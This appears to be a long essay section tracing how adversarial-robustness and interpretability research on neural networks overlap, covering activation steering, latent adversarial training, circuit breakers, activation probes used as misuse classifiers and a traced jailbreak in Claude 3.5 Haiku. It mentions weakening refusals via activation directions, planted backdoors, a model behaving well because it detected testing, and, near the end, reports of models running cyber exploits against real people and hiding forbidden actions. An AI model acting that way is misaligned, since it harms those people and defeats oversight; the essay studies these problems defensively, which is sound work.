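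"Representation Engineering" tested reading mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32.3% under the usual scoring, which takes the answer with the highest probability under the model. Choosing answers by a direction in the activations associated with truthfulness raised the average to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Asking the models to rate how true each answer was gave 47.2%, so part of the improvement was possible without reading activations.

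Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often knew the right answer and were being dishonest. Their results show that the activations contain information that the usual scoring does not capture. Dishonesty is a stronger claim, because the usual scoring selects the answer that is the most probable text, and a popular misconception is often quite probable.

The procedure resembles Golland's search for the direction that separates two groups of brain scans, but it uses a model's activations instead of its input. In both cases, the direction that explains a difference can also be used to create it. Someone with access to a model's activations can use such a direction to weaken the model's refusals.

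### Adversarial training on activations

Interpretability research also gave defenders a reason to work on a model's internal activations. Several studies had suggested that fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to refuse, changes the model only superficially. Jain and colleagues compared it to a wrapper around unchanged abilities. If so, training against particular prompts might leave the harmful ability in place, where a different prompt could still elicit it.

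Sheshadri and colleagues, who included Casper, adapted Mądry's min-max training to this problem. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into a reply. For each harmful request, they had a harmless reply y and a harmful one ỹ. The attacker finds a perturbation δ of the activations that makes the harmful reply more likely:

minimise over δ: loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

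Training then adjusts the weights θ to make the harmless reply likely despite the perturbation:

minimise over θ: loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

In the three-pixel network, f produces the activations (0.7, 1.1) and g computes the score 2u₁ − u₂ − 0.1 = 0.2, which means class A. With an L2 limit of 0.1, the worst perturbation to the activations is (−0.089, +0.045). It lowers the score to −0.02 and changes the answer to B, while the pixels stay the same. Training would then adjust the weights so that the perturbed activations still give A.

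Sheshadri and colleagues trained language models against attacks on their activations that aimed for a specific unwanted reply, whereas most earlier work on language models had let the attacker push the model away from the right reply in any direction. They attacked four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and changed only the activations for the prompt. They hoped that, because activations represent more abstract features than tokens do, this training would remove the mechanisms behind a behaviour and so also protect against attacks not used in training.

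The results below are for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Attack success is the unweighted average of six success rates, one for direct requests and one for each of five attacks.

| Training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Attack success | Relative training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 19.6% | none |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 6.0% | 1 |
| Refusal training with attacks on embeddings and activations | 61.3% | 1.8% | 9 |

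The last row combines attacks on activations with attacks on embeddings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. On the older Llama-2, where the researchers also tried embeddings alone, the combination was the most robust on average. It matched or beat R2D2, a form of adversarial training that searches for attack text, on all but one measure, and needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network. It needed fewer because it changes continuous activations with a few gradient steps instead of searching through combinations of tokens.

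Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method on planted backdoors, like the triggers in Casper's benchmark for image classifiers. Hubinger and colleagues had found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor in a language model. Training on activations made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, because the attacker could bring out the unwanted behaviour directly. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that people could still find prompts that got past the jailbreak defence.

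An attack on activations can reach states that no text would produce. Training against such attacks is therefore stricter than real attacks require, but it may use some of the model's capacity on harmless states. This could help explain the small drop in general knowledge.

### Redirecting harmful states

The other defence has no attacker in its training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used representation engineering to change what happens inside a model when it starts to produce something harmful. They compared the activations h of a frozen original with the activations h′ of a copy in training. On harmful text, the copy minimises

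max(0, cos(h, h′))

and on ordinary text it minimises

‖h − h′‖₂

The first loss turns the harmful state until it is at right angles to the original, and the second keeps other states close to their original values. If the original state is (0.8, 0.6), a new state of (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of zero with it, and training turns it no further because the first loss uses the maximum of the cosine and zero. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. Later layers that relied on the old direction no longer receive any signal along it, and the reply typically breaks down. The researchers called this method circuit breaking.

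They argued that such a defence needn't anticipate every attack, because different attacks have to lead to similar harmful states. A language model also writes one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control at every step, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to produce one wrong answer.

They evaluated two open models with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. The average covers plain requests and nine kinds of attack. MT-Bench scores general helpfulness out of 10.

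| Model | Complies with plain requests | Average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 57.8% | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, adversarial training (R2D2) | 16.5% | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 4.9% | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 12.4% | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 1.2% | 3.8% | 8.00 |

R2D2 was slightly better on the one attack it was trained against, 7.8% versus 11.2%, but much worse on most others. This is a familiar weakness of adversarial training, which protects best against the attacks used in training. Circuit breakers generalise better across attacks than across kinds of harm. When the researchers trained models on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category, and protection in other categories depended on how closely they resembled it.

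The method also protected a model that takes both images and text. When attacked with projected gradient descent on the image (Mądry's attack), the protected model gave 84% fewer harmful replies than the original. Zou and colleagues pointed out that the method does not solve adversarial examples in general. If an attacker only wants a dog labelled as a cat, there is no harmful state to redirect.

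Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported that a stronger attack with full access to the model succeeded against the published circuit-breaker models every time. Schwinn notes that this result may not carry over to attackers who can only type text, but the original paper had claimed good results even against attackers with full access. As with earlier defences for image classifiers, the low attack success rates it reported were partly due to the weakness of the first attacks.

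### Tracing a refusal that came late

Neither defence explains why a particular request gets past a model that usually refuses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The request hid the name of a dangerous object, so the model had to work out the word before it could answer. The model wrote the word, began to give dangerous information and refused only in the next sentence.

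The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to stand in for the model's neurons, using 30 million features that are mostly inactive. For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next token, and drew the strongest effects as a graph. The graph also includes whatever the features failed to reproduce, marked as error. The researchers used the graph to form hypotheses about the real model, then tested them by strengthening or suppressing features inside that model.

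For a plain version of the request, the graph matches what one would expect. Features for the object combine with features for making it, which activate features for harmful requests and then the refusal. The disguised version went wrong at three stages:

1. The model put the word together in pieces, and each piece affected the output separately. No internal feature stood for the whole word, so there was nothing yet to trigger a refusal.
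2. Once the word was on the page, the model represented the object but didn't connect it to the fact that the user wanted instructions. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active, at only about 30% and 10% of their strength for the plain request.
3. When the model restated the task in its own words, the missing connection appeared. By then it had started a sentence, and features that favour grammatical, consistent text kept it going. The start of a new sentence gave it the opportunity to refuse.

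The second stage has the best experimental support. When Lindsey and colleagues activated a feature for making the object right after the model wrote the word, the model could refuse immediately. Activating general features for the object raised the probability of refusal only from almost nothing to 6%. So the model had not combined the object with the request, as the hypothesis predicted. However, the researchers had to activate the feature at ten times the value it later reached naturally, which is well outside the model's ordinary range.

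The graph was less helpful for the third stage. When the researchers suppressed the features for a new sentence, the model refused directly if they kept its attention patterns fixed, but continued complying if the patterns could change. Attention moves information between tokens, and the method takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot trace an important part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents the case mainly as a conflict between grammar and safety, and leaves out the earlier failure to recognise the request.

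Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples come from the successes. The case is therefore good evidence about one failure but little evidence of how often other failures work the same way. It does explain the error through steps a person can follow, which a list of successful attacks can't do.

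The same study complicates the idea of a single direction for refusal. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features influenced refusals, and they fell loosely into groups. Feature sets trained only on pretraining data, the general text from a model's first stage of training, contained very few refusal features. This suggests that a model learns about kinds of harm from ordinary text and that fine-tuning later connects them to refusal, much as the wrapper comparison implies.

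### Probes as working classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. The model computes those activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. Interpretability researchers have used probes since at least 2016 to find out what information a layer contains. Developers can also use them to flag dangerous requests.

In early work, Anthropic built linear probes to detect bad behaviour in "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors. It trained the probes on generic pairs of questions and answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. But, as with Casper's benchmark, planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones.

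Zou and colleagues compared probes with circuit breakers in 2024. On Mistral-7B, across five settings, a linear probe cut average compliance with harmful requests from 80.6% to 19.0%, a small nonlinear probe cut it to 14.3%, and circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%. The attacker didn't know about the probe, so the comparison overstates how well probes would work against an attacker who did.

Google DeepMind reports the most detailed test on a deployed system. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version scores each token with a weight vector w and takes the average:

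score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Averaging the token scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose 20 tokens score +3 each and all the others score −0.5. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, which is high enough to flag the prompt, but in one of 10,000 tokens it is −0.49. Taking the highest token score avoids this but causes more false alarms on long harmless prompts, which have many more chances to contain a suspicious token. Kramár and colleagues, whose long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, chose to take a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and use the highest result.

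| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest token, 20 scores per token | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

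The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The paper says that one of its probes outperformed every language model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error in its main table. Cost is a better argument for probes. When a probe made the clear decisions and Flash handled the uncertain 8%, the error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of error were wide, and the cost was about a fiftieth of using Flash for everything.

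These results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic also began using the model's own activations to detect misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of its safeguard, which used separate language models to screen conversations. This added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and led to refusals in an additional 0.38% of a sample of ordinary conversations. In 2025 Anthropic found that a classifier that reused the model's activations and added about one layer of computation could slightly outperform a separate one, but warned that it still needed testing against attackers who adapt. Its next system uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.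 Anthropic says this adds about 1% to computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. This matters when an attack has to get past both. If each misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same attacks.

A developer can deploy a probe knowing that a direction in the activations predicts harmful requests, without knowing what the direction means. GAVEL, a research project described in SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), tries to make detection interpretable. It detects smaller elements in the activations, such as "create content" and "personal information", and combines them with logical rules to recognise phishing, for example. The rules resemble Mu and Andreas's formulas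 for units, except that in GAVEL a person writes the formula and the network's activations have to satisfy it.

### Whether features stay the same when the input barely changes

Anyone who monitors a model through sparse autoencoder features needs those features to be stable. But the list of active features can change abruptly, as a saliency map can when a unit switches off. Suppose an autoencoder for the toy model's pentagon network keeps only the best-matching direction. Activations of (0.81, 0.58) match feature 1 at 0.81 and feature 2 at 0.80, so the autoencoder outputs feature 1. At (0.81, 0.60), the matches are 0.81 and 0.82, so it outputs feature 2. Practical autoencoders keep more directions, but those near the cut-off can swap in the same way.

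Gorton and Lewis found that attacked images activated more autoencoder directions, which suggests some instability, but those attacks were meant to change the classifier's answer. A proper test would keep the answer the same and search for a change in the features, as Ghorbani's attack did with saliency maps. For a language model, a researcher could replace words with synonyms and count how many of the strongest features remain.

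The test would also have to separate features that change because the model is processing the input differently from features that change while the model's activations and behaviour stay nearly the same. The second kind would be unreliable. In the late refusal that Lindsey and colleagues traced, disguising the request greatly weakened the features for harm, but those features were probably accurate because the model had not yet recognised the request. Neither the image experiment nor the refusal case tests for unreliable features of this kind, so the stability of language-model features remains an open question.

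### Whether robust training makes language models easier to read

Adversarial training gave image classifiers clearer gradients and better pictures of their units. The evidence from these defences doesn't establish a similar benefit for language models. Sheshadri and colleagues judged their jailbreak defence by general ability and resistance to attack, neither of which shows whether the activations became easier to interpret.

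When a model trained with circuit breakers processed the start of a harmful reply, its activations turned away from the original model's from the tenth layer on and often became much larger. Zou and colleagues suggested that a probe could detect this change. Training therefore made harmful states easier to detect, but only by giving them a conspicuous mark, which is quite different from making the network's ordinary concepts clearer.

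Whether adversarial training makes language models easier to interpret depends on why it does so for image classifiers. If robust image classifiers are easier to interpret because people also ignore tiny pixel changes, there is little reason to expect the same benefit from perturbing activations, which people never see. If the benefit comes from suppressing responses to inputs unlike real data, it could carry over, since attacks on activations also produce states that real text doesn't. Under the superposition account, language models should also benefit, because training would reduce interference between features.

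Researchers could test these predictions by training two copies of a language model on the same text, attacking the activations of only one during training, and fitting a sparse autoencoder to each. If interference has fallen in the robust copy, it should need fewer active features for the same reconstruction error. People or another model should also be able to predict more accurately when one of its features will respond, given a description of that feature. The two copies would need similar general ability, because a model that has lost information would also be easier to describe.

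## How far people, venues and names joined the two lines into one field

If the two lines of research had merged, the same people would now be asking one question, publishing in the same places and accepting the same tests of success. Whether the same people work in both lines is the easiest of these to check, because their names are on the papers.

### Researchers who worked on both

| Researchers | Work on attacks or robustness | Work on what networks learn |
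|---|---|---|
| Erhan | The 2013 paper on adversarial examples | Images that activate a unit (2009) |
| Fergus | The same 2013 paper | Reconstructions from activations, with Zeiler (2013) |
| Goodfellow | The fast gradient sign method (2014) | Sanity checks for saliency maps (2018) |
| Gilmer | A comment on non-robust features (2019) | The same sanity checks (2018) |
| Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune | Fooling images (2014) | Clearer pictures of units (2015, 2016) |
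| Mądry's group at MIT | Min-max training (2017) | Gradients and units of robust networks (2018, 2019) |
| Goh | Tests of robust feature leakage (2019) | The units of CLIP (2021) |
| Casper | Training against attacks on activations (2024) | The benchmark of planted flaws (2023) |
| Zou | Circuit breakers (2024) | Representation engineering (2023) |

The two lines of research have overlapped from the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks to recent defences for language models. Researchers moved between them in both directions. Erhan and Fergus had visualised units before they co-wrote work on adversarial examples, while Mądry's group began with a defence and then studied what the defended networks had learned.

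For some of these researchers, the work in both columns was a single project. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced fooling images while hoping to see what a network had learned about how a class looks. Mądry's group explained attacks by what networks learn from data, so their security question was also a question about interpretation. Goodfellow's two papers are much less closely related, since the sanity checks can be understood without knowing about adversarial examples.

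The table includes only people who crossed over, so it can't show how common crossing over was. Olah, for instance, has published mainly on interpretability, and Biggio and Roli mainly on security. Estimating how common it was would require randomly sampling authors from each side and counting how many had published on the other. The author list of the 2013 paper is also weaker evidence than it looks, given Szegedy's account of how the two topics ended up together.

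### Distill and the teams around Olah

Distill, an online journal that ran from 2016 to 2021, came closest to being a shared venue. It published Olah's article on feature visualisation, the activation atlas and the study of CLIP's units, and in 2019 it hosted the debate on whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. Readers who came for the pictures of units would also have come across Nakkiran's and Goh's experiments on attacks.

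The exchange was useful but uneven. Distill's interpretability articles used adversarial examples either as the noise that a good visualisation should avoid or as a check on what an atlas seemed to show. But the paper that started the debate had come out elsewhere, and Distill did not become the usual place for robustness researchers to publish their attacks and defences.

Olah took this style of research with him from Google Brain to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the main steps in its history of the field's name. Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series in Distill that tried to explain units through the weights that connect them. Some of them then left for Anthropic and started the Transformer Circuits thread, which took the same approach to language models. *Toy Models of Superposition*,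 with its experiment on adversarial vulnerability, came from this group. The team was therefore still interested in attacks after the move, but it now published on its own site instead of in a journal that also printed other people's work on robustness.

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most research from the wider community around this work circulated on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing at all, because they feared that a better understanding of models would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Robustness research depends on outsiders trying to break each new defence, as Schwinn did with circuit breakers. Outsiders test a finding less when it circulates mainly among people who already know each other.

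### Two surveys, one from each side

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, claimed that adversarial robustness had become one of the main sources of explanations of deep networks. In their geometric argument, a classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label, and for most deep networks nobody can write down where the boundaries between these regions lie. An attack finds a place where a boundary passes close to a given image, so researchers can use attacks to study the boundaries.

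They illustrate this with flat slices through the space of images:

V(α₁, α₂) = f(x + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂)

Here x is an image, u₁ and u₂ are two perpendicular directions of length 1, and V is the network's prediction at each point of the slice. The boundary usually appears far from the image when the directions are random, but very close when one is taken from an attack.

In the three-pixel network, for example, moving from (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) along (1, −1, 0) leaves the score at 0.2 for as far as the pixel range allows, because brightening the first pixel and darkening the second cancel out. Moving directly against the gradient reaches the boundary after a distance of only 0.034. A slice containing only directions like the first would make the classifier look perfectly safe.

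However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use "explanation" differently from how Olah or Bau would. They want to know why networks generalise to new images and how training shapes them. The distance to a decision boundary is relevant to those questions, but it doesn't show what a unit detects. They also treat the greater readability of robust networks as a finding that still needed confirmation. Although they were robustness researchers proposing a link to explanation, they observe that their colleagues were still "mostly preoccupied" with security risks.

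The proposal from the interpretability side came two years later. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the internal structure of networks. To their knowledge, they were the first to survey a number of connections between interpretability and adversarial robustness. If they were right, nobody had surveyed those connections in the nine years since the 2013 paper, which makes it hard to argue that the two lines had merged.

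The survey describes some quite specific connections. Researchers had used Network Dissection to find which units an adversarial example exploits. Others had estimated each unit's importance by averaging over many ways of removing the other units, then used the estimates to choose which units to change to make the network more robust. The survey also lists polysemantic units as a weakness that attackers can use, citing Mu and Andreas's pasted objects as part of the evidence.

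Räuker and colleagues put adversarial techniques and saliency maps for inputs outside the scope of their survey, while calling both valuable. The survey treats robustness as one of five neighbouring topics, along with network compression, modularity, the human visual system and continual learning (teaching a network new tasks without making it forget old ones). It also reports links between interpretability and network compression, but few people would say those two had become one field.

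The survey also calls existing interpretability research "largely unproductive" and recommends more work on adversaries, debugging and benchmarks. Casper, one of its lead authors, followed that recommendation in his own research, publishing the benchmark of planted flaws a year later.

### Casper's case that the two studies are inseparable

Casper went on to argue that the studies of interpretability and adversaries are inseparable. One of his reasons was that an interpretability tool can guide the design of an attack, and an attack can reveal what a network relies on. The noodles in the wok and his own adversarial patches are examples. He added that networks trained to be robust tend to be more interpretable, and that the reverse also holds.

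Casper himself considers a less exciting explanation for this last observation. Robustness and readability could both be side effects of regularisation, meaning any constraint that discourages a network from fitting its training data in needlessly complicated ways. Etmann's gradient penalty, which produced both, is one such constraint. If regularisation explains most of the link, the two properties share a cause, and researchers could study either without knowing much about the other. Casper considers the evidence on this inconclusive.

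Casper's remaining reason concerns hidden misbehaviour in advanced AI systems. A model might behave well on everything its developers try but contain a harmful mechanism that only a rare input would trigger. Testing more inputs may never find the trigger, but inspecting the model's internals or attacking its activations directly could reveal the mechanism. Casper cites Evan Hubinger's 2020 collection of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. All 11 involve interpretability tools or relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker doesn't have to produce a real input.

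The "or" weakens the argument because if a proposal can use either approach, the two are substitutes that separate groups could develop without reading each other's papers. Sheshadri's training against attacks on activations, which Casper helped write up, is better support because it needed both Mądry's min-max procedure and the idea, from studies of model internals, that fine-tuning leaves harmful abilities in place.

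"Inseparable" is best read as advice. Casper gives good reasons for doing the two kinds of research together, but he would hardly have needed to argue for it if most researchers were already doing so.

### Roots in language research, causal analysis and neuroscience

Much of today's interpretability research would probably exist even if nobody had discovered adversarial examples. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace one large part of it to computational linguistics, where by 2016 researchers were testing whether networks that process text had learned grammar. BlackboxNLP, a workshop for this research, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

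These researchers used probes, studied single neurons and mapped which words a model attends to. They also studied the geometry of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Word2vec, a method from 2013, popularised the idea that directions among these vectors carry meaning. Szegedy and colleagues drew on this research that same year to argue that directions matter more than units. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the idea forward to steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. The adversarial half of Szegedy and colleagues' paper played no part in that development.

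Probing researchers also developed their own version of the sanity checks. Around 2018, several studies found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, which suggested that the probes were learning the task themselves. At about the same time, Adebayo and colleagues were randomising the weights of image classifiers. Comparing a result with a random baseline is ordinary scientific practice, so neither group needed to learn it from the other or from researchers who attack classifiers.

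Causal analysis is another source. Saphra and Wiegreffe use "causal mechanism" to mean a function with lawlike regularities that turns some variables of a system into others. Their example is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, locate an earlier "A", and others pick out the token that followed it. Together, they form an induction head. To confirm such an account, researchers change the model's activations and observe the effect on its output. A common method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. Two groups had applied it to neural networks by 2020.

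Patching is a little like an attack on activations, since both replace a model's internal values and observe the effect. But a patch uses values that the model produced for another input, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging values within a limit.

The habit of studying one unit at a time came from neuroscience. In their review of the field's open problems, Sharkey and colleagues connect it to the neuron doctrine, the view that single neurons are the basic units of the nervous system. They list Erhan's 2009 study and the 2013 paper among the early studies of neurons in artificial networks. They thus treat the 2013 paper as a forerunner of the field, but for its pages on units. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also presents mechanistic interpretability as a bridge between neuroscience and AI, and compares it with the way scientists study physical systems.

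The field looks different from inside computer vision, where most early work on adversarial images took place. Saphra examined the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that more than three times as many cited CVPR, a major vision conference, as cited any of the ACL's conferences. To a vision researcher, interpretability meant explaining image classifiers, and a common origin with adversarial examples would have seemed natural. Most of the linguists' work lay outside computer vision. The count measures how central vision was to machine learning, not how often robustness and interpretability papers cite each other, which would test a merger more directly.

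### How "mechanistic interpretability" got its name

Chris Olah coined the term, and it first appeared in public in the Circuits thread. Anthropic's 2021 report on transformers gave the first explicit definition, which compared the work to a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The name has since acquired several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four:

| Meaning | What it covers | Example |
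|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Explanations through causal mechanisms inside the network | Induction heads |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's weights or activations | A probe that only reads activations |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that adopted the name | A gradient attribution study by its members |
| Broad cultural | All AI interpretability, especially of language models | The linguists' earlier probing studies |

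Some researchers want a still narrower technical meaning that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not qualify under that definition, because someone would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and turns the retrieved token into a prediction.

A typical adversarial attack is not mechanistic under either technical meaning, because it uses the weights to compute a gradient but doesn't describe anything inside the network. Zou's circuit breakers change internal states to stop harmful replies, but they work without anyone explaining what those states mean. The cultural meanings depend on who did the research, so the same method can count as mechanistic in one paper and not in another.

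Attacks may still have helped bring about the name. Olah has said more than once that he wanted to set the study of circuits apart from saliency maps, the dominant explanation method in vision. Saliency maps were losing credibility by 2020, and the critical studies that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite include Ghorbani's attacks on the maps, Heo's manipulated networks and Slack's disguised racist classifier. If these attacks did contribute, robustness research influenced the field by discrediting its main rival. But how far they affected Olah's thinking is a guess, because the list of critical studies comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe, and his reported remarks concern the contrast with saliency maps.

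The contrast did not last, and researchers who call their work mechanistic have since returned to gradient attribution as one tool among others. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded a well-known study that used patching to edit facts in a language model.

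When the Circuits researchers turned from images to language in 2021, language research already had its own interpretability community, and many of the newcomers didn't know its work. Some had come from outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that language models might threaten human survival. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called Zou and Hendrycks's research on reading and controlling a model's representations important, but complained that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Jacob Andreas, who had pasted igloos into pictures of corridors with Mu in 2020, joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing again. He later wondered whether mechanistic and other interpretability researchers were divided mainly by their social networks.

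Zou is one of the clearest examples of someone who worked on both robustness and interpretability. Belinkov's complaint about him was fair, which shows that the parts of interpretability were only loosely connected to each other, and even more loosely to robustness. A researcher could link an attack to an explanation and still have little connection to most of the people who study explanations.

Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources, helped to spread the name "mechanistic interpretability" by giving millions in grants for the research. Students wanted to work on it, and linguists began to use the label to show that their research was relevant. By 2024, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the term had grown to cover the work of all interpretability researchers. A year later, *Unboxing the Black Box* reported that academics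 had not broadly adopted it. The two accounts could both be right about different groups. Both describe friction between the linguists and the newcomers, but neither describes interpretability research merging with robustness research.

### Separate programmes and agendas

Funders have also treated the subjects as distinct. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up one programme for explainable AI and another for defending AI against deception. A research group could win money from either without working on the other subject. Separate funding doesn't prevent cooperation, but it rewards researchers for meeting different goals, in this case explanations that users can work with and resistance to attack.

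Some research agendas cover only one of the two subjects. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 agenda, treats robustness as a major topic, but one contributor has said that he excluded interpretability because he doubted the mechanistic approach. He knew both subjects and was judging which research would pay off, so the omission is more telling than one made through ignorance.

How a company divides its staff is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Research* page lists interpretability and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models, as separate teams. But the red team's stated aim is to find out what models are capable of, which only partly overlaps with adversarial robustness. Separate teams can also share methods. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, for example, use the model's own activations.

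### What interpretability researchers say they do now

Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, define the field by its aim of understanding the mechanisms behind networks' capabilities in order to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. Robustness can be one of those goals, but the definition does not depend on adversarial attacks.

Since then, two of the best-known teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced the change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team would instead work directly on safety problems and measure progress with specific tasks. They said this work was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the label didn't matter much.

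One reason for the change was a failed prediction about robustness. The team had expected an interpretable classifier to be more robust, but a probe that used a few features from a sparse autoencoder mostly did not cope better with data unlike its training data. The test used unfamiliar data rather than attacks, so it doesn't contradict the results from adversarially trained image classifiers. Those results also came from changing how the network itself learned, whereas training a probe leaves the network unchanged. Still, this was one of the few predictions that interpretability researchers had based on a link between interpretability and robustness.

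Their example of useful work came from Anthropic. In safety tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it could often tell that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The procedure resembles an attack on activations, since it perturbs a model's internal state to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't reveal. But the team chose the direction for its meaning rather than searching, as an attacker would, for the one that did the most damage.

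Lindsey (2026) described Anthropic's own change of direction a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December. The team had historically aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studies of how models think at other levels of abstraction. Anthropic's models had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The company needed to know what a model had been "thinking" in such cases, and the model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps.

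Cammarata has not given up on the older aim. He thinks researchers abandoned the direct study of neurons and circuits too early because networks looked tangled, and turned to second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to untangle them. He wants to study the network's own parts again, using AI agents to run the experiments. He disagrees with users of autoencoders about the right unit of explanation, and adversarial attacks have little part in that disagreement.

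The practical turn brings interpretability closer to robustness in one respect. Lindsey wants to build monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, and any monitor can become a target for evasion. He is mainly concerned with evasion by a model whose reasoning is no longer visible, while robustness researchers usually plan for a person trying to get past a classifier. Kramár and Engels, who helped write the Google DeepMind announcement, then led the study of probes for Gemini, and the techniques in that study did little against attackers who adapt. Monitors that read activations will therefore need the same testing against adaptive attackers that robustness researchers give their own defences.
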